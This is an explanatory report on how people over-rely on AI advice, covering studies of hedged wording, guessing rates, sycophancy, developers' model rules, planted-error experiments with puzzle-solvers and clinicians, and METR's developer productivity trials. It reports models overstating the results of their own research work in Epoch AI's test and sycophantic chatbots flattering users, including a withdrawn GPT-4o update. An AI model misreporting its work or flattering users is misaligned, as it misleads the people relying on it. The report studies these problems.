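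In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The gain seemed to come from accepting fewer wrong answers, although participants still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. How a chatbot words its doubt may therefore matter as well as when it expresses it.

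### How often newer models guess

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer, and leading models differ greatly in how often they do. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and published results in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

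| Model | Company | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate". A rate of 59% means that, of the questions the model did not get right, it answered 59% wrongly and declined to answer the rest. The rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

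Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. It gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 30, or about 18, and declines 12. Model B answers only 50 correctly, but it gives wrong answers to 4% of the other 50, or 2, and declines 48. About one in five of A's answers is wrong, compared with one in 26 of B's.

A user who accepts every answer gets more right answers from A than from B, but over-relies on A nine times as often. She is better off with B if a wrong answer does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good. She is also better off with B if she can easily find the missing answers elsewhere, because B shows her which questions she still needs to look up.

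Tests may encourage language models to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give a model credit for a right answer and none for admitting that it doesn't know. A guess can only raise the score, as in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, so companies that train models to do well on these tests end up with models that guess.

The Artificial Analysis test covered factual questions and did not involve users, so it cannot show how many of the wrong guesses people would have believed.

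Models' reports on longer pieces of work can also be misleading. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. This was one difficult research task, so it doesn't show how often models overstate ordinary work. It does show that the problem persists in models newer than those Steyvers and colleagues tested. An overstated write-up may also be harder to notice than a wrong fact, because many users read the write-up to avoid going through the work themselves.

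### Agreement that pleases the user

Sycophancy is agreement that pleases the user whether or not the user is right. It makes right answers harder to tell from wrong ones because people reasonably treat agreement as evidence. Suppose a user's first guess on yes-or-no questions is right 60% of the time, and a chatbot that does not know her guess is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 56 of 100 questions and both be right on 48 of them. When the chatbot agrees with her, the chance that she is right rises from 60% to 86%.

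If she tells the chatbot her guess and it simply repeats that guess on half of the questions, they agree on 78 questions and are right on 54 of them, or 69%. If it always repeats her guess, its agreement gives her no information and the figure is 60%. When they disagree, the chatbot is right 73% of the time, whether it repeats half of her guesses or none. But when it repeats half, they disagree only half as often, and she can't tell which agreements are genuine.

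In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) list warning signs that a conversation could mislead someone, including requests to confirm a suspicion and questions with a preferred answer. They argue that the harm can build up through many small affirmations, none of which looks wrong by itself. If so, checking answers one at a time could miss it. The paper proposes a framework for governing emotionally engaging chatbots and does not test whether harm builds up this way.

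*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested how sycophancy affects problem-solving by asking 24 novices to find faults in machine-learning models with the help of two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. Participants were less likely to correct their misconceptions and spent more time relying on unhelpful responses when they used the more sycophantic chatbot. Most did not notice that it was excessively sycophantic. The experiment is small, but each participant used both chatbots, so differences between people are unlikely to explain the result.

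In a larger study of personal advice, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic responses about personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

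Conflicts of this kind rarely have a right answer, so the study doesn't measure over-reliance. Its results on trust are still relevant, because if people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, their ratings are a poor guide to its accuracy, and training it on those ratings may make it more sycophantic.

### What developers say their models should do

Several AI companies publish rules for how they want their models to behave, and some of these concern confidence, honesty and dependence. The rules are evidence of what a company intends, but not of whether its models follow them or whether users accept fewer wrong answers as a result.

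OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours in the original version of the company's rules, the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that by February 2025 the Spec also contained a rule against sycophancy. The sycophancy rule was stronger because only a user's or developer's explicit instruction could override it, whereas expressing uncertainty was a guideline that a model could drop if the context suggested that the user didn't want it.

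With the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI also began testing how well its models follow the document. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the company used prompts written by AI and reviewed by experts, and ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. Early results showed some improvement. Two months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because training had made the model too flattering, although the company already had a written rule against sycophancy. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

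OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026, and two of them bear on reliance. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they know and what they are uncertain about, and to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Users can ask a model to argue for a particular view, but the model should not adopt that view just because the user would probably like it.

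OpenAI wants its models to raise things the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them, according to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It wants to avoid a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which would fail users when they most need help, and one that decides for itself what they really want, which would be paternalistic. Before someone sends an angry email, for example, the model might suggest that they could regret it.

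Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in practice, and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. This is a real weakness for questions of reliance, because it is much easier to agree that a chatbot should admit uncertainty than to decide how sure it must be before it can leave out a warning. Readers can't use the warnings in a summary to choose which figures to check if every figure is marked as uncertain or none are.

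The new Spec also drops most of the detailed guidance on style, so that chatbots can adapt to what people prefer. If people prefer longer answers, and longer answers make them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, a chatbot that suits their taste may also be harder for them to judge. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI cautions that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

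In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to acknowledge when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Claude should also not encourage people to rely on it when this is against their real interests. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, a user who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it.

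That standard concerns long-term dependence more than over-reliance on particular answers. The rules on expressing uncertainty are more relevant to the latter, and they resemble the matched wording that Steyvers and colleagues simulated. Such wording works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and training makes the text reflect that confidence.

Microsoft's rules are the least developed of the three. The company released a 37-page draft in September 2026. It focuses on keeping humans in control of very capable AI, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). That only partly addresses over-reliance, because a user who can stop or overrule a model at any time may still accept a wrong figure in a summary. Microsoft has opened the draft to public consultation and intends it to guide the development of its models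 from 2027, so it can't yet have changed how people rely on them.

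## Accepting wrong answers

People lose most from a chatbot's wrong answer when they would have found the right one alone. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often this happens in three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants, registering their predictions in advance. Participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

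Participants with access to AI could open a chatbot beside each puzzle. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Shaw and Nave gave it hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and always with a short explanation. Participants could question it, ignore it or overrule it. The model's age matters little here because the researchers decided when the chatbot would be wrong.

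### How often participants followed the chatbot

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 had no chatbot and 238 did.

| | Right answers, all puzzles | Puzzles on which participants opened the chatbot | Followed its answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | – | – |
| Chatbot right | 71.0% | 54.4% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot wrong | 31.5% | 52.8% | 79.8% |

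All of these figures come from the 359 people in this experiment, not from the full 1,372. The accuracy figures include puzzles on which participants never opened the chatbot, while the figure of about 80% for following wrong answers covers only puzzles on which they did. Of all the puzzles for which the chatbot would have given a wrong answer, participants asked for the answer and followed it on about 42%.

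Participants who followed a wrong answer might have got the puzzle wrong without the chatbot too. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many presumably gave the same tempting answer that the chatbot would have given. The fall in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but they could only affect participants who opened the chatbot. Dividing 14.3 by 52.8% gives a loss of about 27 points each time someone asked. So for every 100 wrong answers participants received, they followed about 80. About 27 of those replaced a right answer, and participants would have got most of the rest wrong anyway.

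The same calculation for right answers gives a gain of about 46 points each time someone asked. The gain is larger because the puzzles are difficult, so participants would have got more of them wrong than right on their own.

Access to the chatbot also raised confidence by 11.7 points, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Shaw and Nave asked participants to rate their confidence only once, at the end, so this figure compares two groups and doesn't measure confidence in particular answers. Some of the rise was justified, because the chatbot was right about half the time and access to it raised average accuracy from 46% to about 51%. But participants who had faced more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

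In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked participants to rate their confidence after every puzzle. Participants were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Their confidence gave some indication of whether they had solved a puzzle, but not of whether the chatbot had misled them.

### Time pressure, payment and personality

In the second experiment, 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, and about half had 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, but the limit did not make people more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Those who opened the chatbot followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it.

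Time pressure made the chatbot more useful. The table compares results for participants who opened the chatbot at least twice with all participants' accuracy on the puzzle without it.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

With the time limit, seeing a right answer raised scores by about 39 points instead of 33, and seeing a wrong one lowered them by about 20 points instead of 26. The comparison is rough because the frequent users selected themselves. But a wrong answer does less harm to people in a hurry, since they would often have made a mistake anyway.

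The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they asked for an answer and it was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

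Wrong answers still lowered accuracy considerably. Participants who got payment and feedback solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was wrong, a drop of almost 19 points. In the other group, accuracy fell by only about 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%. Payment and feedback therefore improved people's own reasoning more than their resistance to bad advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of immediate feedback, which most chatbot users don't get.

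Personal traits also predicted who followed wrong answers. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation higher in trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer. Those who enjoy effortful thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, apparently mainly because they opened it less often. Once they had opened it, they followed wrong answers about as often as anyone else. When Shaw and Nave combined all three experiments, however, they found that people with this trait did resist wrong answers more. These are correlations, so they don't show that making someone less trusting would make them more careful.

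### Whether "System 3" explains the results

Many psychologists describe thinking as the work of a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, the reasoning that people get from AI. In their theory, people bypass System 2 during cognitive surrender but still use it during cognitive offloading.

The theory predicts that people's accuracy will rise when the chatbot is right and fall when it is wrong. The experiments confirm this, but almost any theory in which people sometimes take advice would predict the same result. People who weigh the chatbot's answer carefully and are sometimes persuaded by it would show the same pattern as people who copy it without thinking, though the effect might be smaller.

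Shaw and Nave inferred, rather than observed, how much participants thought, using the answers they gave when the chatbot was open and wrong. Across the three experiments, participants gave the chatbot's answer in 73.2% of these cases, which Shaw and Nave classified as surrender. In another 19.7%, which they classified as offloading, participants rejected the chatbot's answer and were right. Participants rejected it but were still wrong in the remaining 7.1%.

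This classification can mislabel people. Someone who wrongly works out that the ball costs 10 cents, then asks the chatbot and finds that it agrees, has done some thinking but counts as having surrendered. A person who glances at the chatbot's answer, ignores it and solves the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded, although the chatbot did none of the work. The classification also leaves out cases where the chatbot was right, so it misses people who surrendered by copying a right answer without reading the explanation.

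Shaw and Nave argue that the third experiment helps to distinguish surrender from a simple belief that AI is usually right. If participants only held that belief, feedback that exposed the chatbot's errors should have weakened it. But feedback and payment did weaken their deference, since the rate of rejection doubled. Participants also had few chances to find out whether the chatbot's advice was good. Someone who opened it on half of six puzzles would have had only three.

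The theory also builds on two older systems whose roles are disputed. De Neys points out in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* that influential accounts blame errors in logic on a failure to correct an intuitive answer with a deliberate one. These accounts assume that the correct answer has to come from deliberation. If intuition can sometimes produce it, a quick rejection of the chatbot's answer isn't evidence that the person used System 2.

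A stronger test would record whether people attempt a puzzle before they open the chatbot, or compare how they respond to the same answers from a chatbot and from a person. In the experiment described earlier, physicians did about as badly with wrong advice attributed to a human expert as with wrong advice attributed to an AI system, which suggests that ordinary advice-taking explains at least part of the effect. For now, "System 3" is mostly a name for the chatbot's part in a decision, though the fall in accuracy is well established.

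### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Participants in those experiments had to solve each puzzle or get it wrong, but in ordinary life people can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI changes how willing people are to decline. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could leave any question blank or say that they didn't know.

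The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong, so they chose obscure details and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult the model declined only 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

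The other three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. Participants in the groups with money gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Experiment 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Experiment 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
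| Experiment 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Experiment 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Experiment 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiment 3, the researchers reminded participants of the money before every question. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. Neither change affected the main result much: people with AI rarely declined to answer, and they got far fewer answers right.

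Money made people more careful, but they still answered too often. At these stakes, answering pays only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 3, participants with AI answered 16% of questions correctly and about 76% incorrectly, and lost an average of 36 cents over six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents.

Participants in experiment 2 also rated their confidence in each answer. In the groups without money, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, compared with 37.7 and 73.5 in the groups with money. The paper's abstract describes confidence as having nearly doubled, which fits the groups with money, but in the groups without money it was about two and a half times as high with AI.

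Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't quite follow, because participants didn't know that. Someone who has no idea what colour a turtle is in an Italian cartoon has good reason to say she doesn't know. If an AI tells her it is green, she has a reason to answer, and the strength of that reason depends on how often she thinks such answers are right. The researchers also found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered five of the six questions correctly, so people used to those models would have had some grounds for trusting the advice.

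The fall in right answers is harder to defend. When no money was at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of answers right, compared with 27.5% for those without it, so many must have given a wrong answer when they would otherwise have given a right one. Some of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the researchers accepted green, brown or blue for the turtle. But anyone who vaguely remembered a film had evidence that the AI's answer was wrong, and many people seem to have given that evidence too little weight. The experiments can't show how often people would say "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right, when saying it less would often be an improvement.

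### Clinicians and wrong advice

The people answering film trivia and logic puzzles had little at stake, and most had no special knowledge. Clinicians have years of training and a professional duty to check, but expertise gave only partial protection in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described earlier. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, according to Sánchez. Both groups were then far less accurate than the very experienced radiologists. The AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists responded to advice they believed came from a machine, not how they used a real product.

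People can also accept a wrong answer from a real system when it fails to flag a problem. Sánchez reviews a small study in which ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many such cases.

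Physicians who have learned about AI's weaknesses can also show *automation bias*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from GPT-4o. One group received the suggestions unchanged. For the other, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

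Physicians with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose suggestions included errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. That difference is an average over six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the cases that contained them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so not everyone saw the errors.

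The comparison group had good advice, so some of the difference is help that the other physicians missed, and the trial can't show whether they would have done better with no AI at all. The trial also had no untrained group, so although training did not prevent the harm, it may have reduced it.

A Spanish study avoids two of these problems, because the AI made the errors itself and the comparison group had no AI advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) asked 13 family physicians to each hold 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The assistant used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and the consultations took place in April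 and May 2025.

Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, their list included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The gain of 12.3 percentage points is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The physicians without the assistant could not look anything up, which probably makes the gain larger than it would be in a clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

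The assistant ran in every consultation, even when physicians couldn't see it, so Cusacovich and colleagues could count how often physicians reached its suggestion on their own. The next table gives the share of consultations in which the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion.

| | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
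| Assistant right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Physicians who could see the assistant's wrong suggestions matched them 29 times (57%), and physicians who could not see them made the same mistakes 40% of the time. About 21 of the 29 matches would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the remaining eight or so are a rough estimate of the errors that the assistant caused. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all 29 would have looked like over-reliance. The difference between 57% and 40% could also be due to chance (P = 0.09).

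Seeing the assistant's suggestion raised physicians' agreement with it by about 17 points when it was wrong and 18 when it was right, so they do not seem to have judged which suggestions to follow. They did better with the assistant because it was right nearly twice as often as it was wrong.

The assistant appeared to help most with hard cases. Accuracy with the assistant was 43.9 points higher in the most difficult quarter of cases and 7.7 points lower in the easiest quarter. This pattern is probably exaggerated, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that physicians without the assistant often got wrong, and each case had only about three such consultations. If those few physicians got a case wrong by bad luck, it would count as hard, and the physicians with the assistant would tend to do better on it even if the assistant didn't help them.

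### When following the assistant is sensible

One objection to these experiments is that the AI was wrong far too often. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on half of the puzzles, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model because it failed. People who use a good assistant every day learn that it is usually right, and they may bring a reasonable habit of trusting it to an experiment where researchers have arranged for the AI to fail.

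The objection is correct about total harm. A user who accepts 80% of an assistant's wrong answers accepts 40 errors if it is wrong on 50 of 100 questions, but at most two if it is wrong on two. But experiments with frequent errors may underestimate the share of errors that people accept. Participants who were paid and given feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment rejected twice as many wrong answers, perhaps partly because they saw how often the chatbot failed. Someone whose assistant has been right for weeks gets no such warning. Planted-error experiments are therefore still useful evidence that people will often accept an error when one occurs.

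Following the chatbot was not even a bad strategy in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Participants with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for those without it. If they had behaved in the same way with a less accurate chatbot, they would have broken even when it was right on about 36% of the puzzles:

25.2 × p = 14.3 × (1 − p), so p = 0.36

Here p is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, 25.2 is the gain in points when it is right, and 14.3 is the loss when it is wrong. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw and Nave think deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the important thing is to know when AI is helping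 a person think and when it is doing the thinking.

AI may now be more accurate at medical diagnosis than many of its users. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

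If a generalist had to choose between her own diagnosis and the system's on cases like these, she would do much better to choose the system's. She would also find it hard to improve on its score by overruling it selectively. Out of 100 of the hardest cases, it gets 83 right and 17 wrong. If she rejects a tenth of its right diagnoses, she loses about eight, so she must correct about half of its wrong ones just to match its score. The trial by Goh and colleagues described earlier found a similar result with a much older model, GPT-4, which scored higher alone than the physicians using it did.

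But no physician in Microsoft's comparison used MAI-DxO, so the study doesn't show whether physicians would follow it or which of its mistakes they would catch. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, also points out that the comparison left out the specialists and teams who usually handle such complex cases. A specialist who is right more often than a generalist might correct more of the system's errors and overrule fewer of its right answers.

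Average accuracy also leaves out how much each error matters. A physician who is no better at diagnosis than the system might reasonably follow its first choice and still order a cheap test for a dangerous illness that it ranked second. She may also have information the system lacks, such as that the patient has stopped taking a medicine.

In everyday work, the decision to check a chatbot's answer often depends on how much effort checking takes. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the chance of catching and fixing it and by the harm it would do, outweighs that effort. Suppose one sales figure in 50 is wrong, a wrong figure wastes two hours of other people's time, and looking it up in the report always exposes the error. Each check then saves 2.4 minutes on average. If a check takes one minute, the worker should do it, even though the chatbot is right 98% of the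 time. If she would have to spend an afternoon rebuilding the figure from invoices, she should accept it unless a mistake would do much more harm.

Checking a hard diagnosis is more like rebuilding the figure, because a physician may have to repeat most of the reasoning and could still miss the error. Like Ana, who outscored Ben, she may be following the best policy available to her even if she over-relies on the system whenever it is wrong.

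EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study. To learn when physicians can safely defer to the system, that study would have to record their own diagnoses before they see the system's, then track what happens to patients when the two disagree.

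## Felt speed and measured time

When people decide whether to use an AI assistant for a task, they usually consider how much time it will save, and they often overestimate this. As a result, they may hand over tasks they could have finished sooner alone.

People find it hard to judge whether AI makes them faster, because someone who finishes a task with AI in 71 minutes has to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Randomised experiments can estimate the difference, but only as an average over many tasks.

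### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial of this kind between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 software developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. They worked on open-source projects that they already helped to maintain, and had an average of five years' experience on them. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

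Each developer first listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Developers recorded how long they spent on each task, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. After the trial, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

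The table scales the results to a task that takes an hour without AI. It also includes forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who knew how the trial worked but not how it had turned out.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
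| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

For a task that would take an hour without AI, the developers thought AI had saved them 12 minutes, but it had added 11. The confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, or 61 to 83 minutes for that task, so AI probably did slow them down, but by an uncertain amount. After the trial, their estimate of the time saved had only fallen from 24% to 20%.

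They had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without it. But they misjudged the difference AI would make.

The measured result is more reliable than the developers' estimates, even though they also reported the times behind it. They reported these times one task at a time, usually while recording their screens, and Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown with other measures. Reporting how long a task took is also much easier than guessing how long it would have taken in other circumstances.

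### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' optimism about AI. The developers could always choose not to use AI, so if they had known when it would slow them down, having access to it should not have made them slower. They seem to have kept using it on tasks where it did not help.

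The developers also knew their projects very well, so AI could help them less. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they had most experience with. Some found AI very useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer, who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code), thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

The other three reasons concern the AI tools and the projects. The tools did worse in large, complicated projects and often produced code that the developers could not use. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the code and writing it by hand. The tools also lacked information that nobody had written down. One developer gave the example of a line that had to stay because of an odd case involving older data.

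Screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often. Waiting took only about 4% of their time, so faster responses would not have made up for the slowdown.

One participant, who maintains software that imitates much of a web browser, later published an account of 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. One of the tasks with AI took more than four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes. The AI kept writing tests that didn't follow the project's conventions, despite many examples in neighbouring folders. The developer made a kind of game of getting it to do a repetitive task with as little help as possible, which was more fun than writing similar code again and again, but probably not faster.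 Without AI, the developer wrote the code without distractions. The account can't show what caused the slowdown, since this developer also misjudged some tasks without AI, but it suggests how slower work could feel faster.

Lack of practice with the tools is a less convincing explanation. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who had not, and the slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The only developer with more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI, but one person is too few to establish a pattern. Becker and colleagues warn that all their comparisons between smaller groups are imprecise.

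According to Becker and colleagues, earlier experiments found that AI sped up programmers by 56% in one case and 21% in another, but on artificial tasks. In the first, programmers built a very simple web server, a kind of program that appears many times in a model's training data. Other studies counted the lines of code or pieces of work that programmers submitted, and AI can raise those numbers by making code longer or splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Its result applies to experts working on large projects they know well. Becker and colleagues say it is compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

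### Later tools probably save time

The slowdown was the effect of early-2025 tools and is not a good estimate of what AI does now. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment, by which time more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results in February:

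| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Time for a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so these figures alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. But METR believes the tools probably sped developers up, and that the true saving was larger than the measured one. Its main reason is that the experiment was missing many of the people and tasks AI would have helped most.

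Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, in case METR told them not to use AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI shortens six of them to 57 minutes each and the other four to 15 minutes each. The average across all ten falls to about 40 minutes, a saving of 33%. If the developer keeps the four tasks that AI helps with most out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 5%.

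This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, because developers expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. Some of the missing tasks may have been ones where AI felt indispensable but saved little time. But it seems unlikely that developers were wrong about all of them, especially when they expected a task to take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

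Unfinished tasks could also make the time saved look smaller than it was. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned without it. If people give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, the average time without AI comes out too low. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off people who would have accepted the inconvenience for more money.

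Agents make it harder to measure the time a task takes, because developers can work on something else while an agent is running. If a task takes an hour from start to finish and the developer spends 40 minutes of it on another job, it isn't obvious whether to record 60 minutes or 20. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they used AI.

For these reasons, METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown since early 2025. It did not publish the developers' average estimate of the time they had saved, so the second experiment can't show whether the gap between felt and measured speed has narrowed.

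### Faster work and more valuable work

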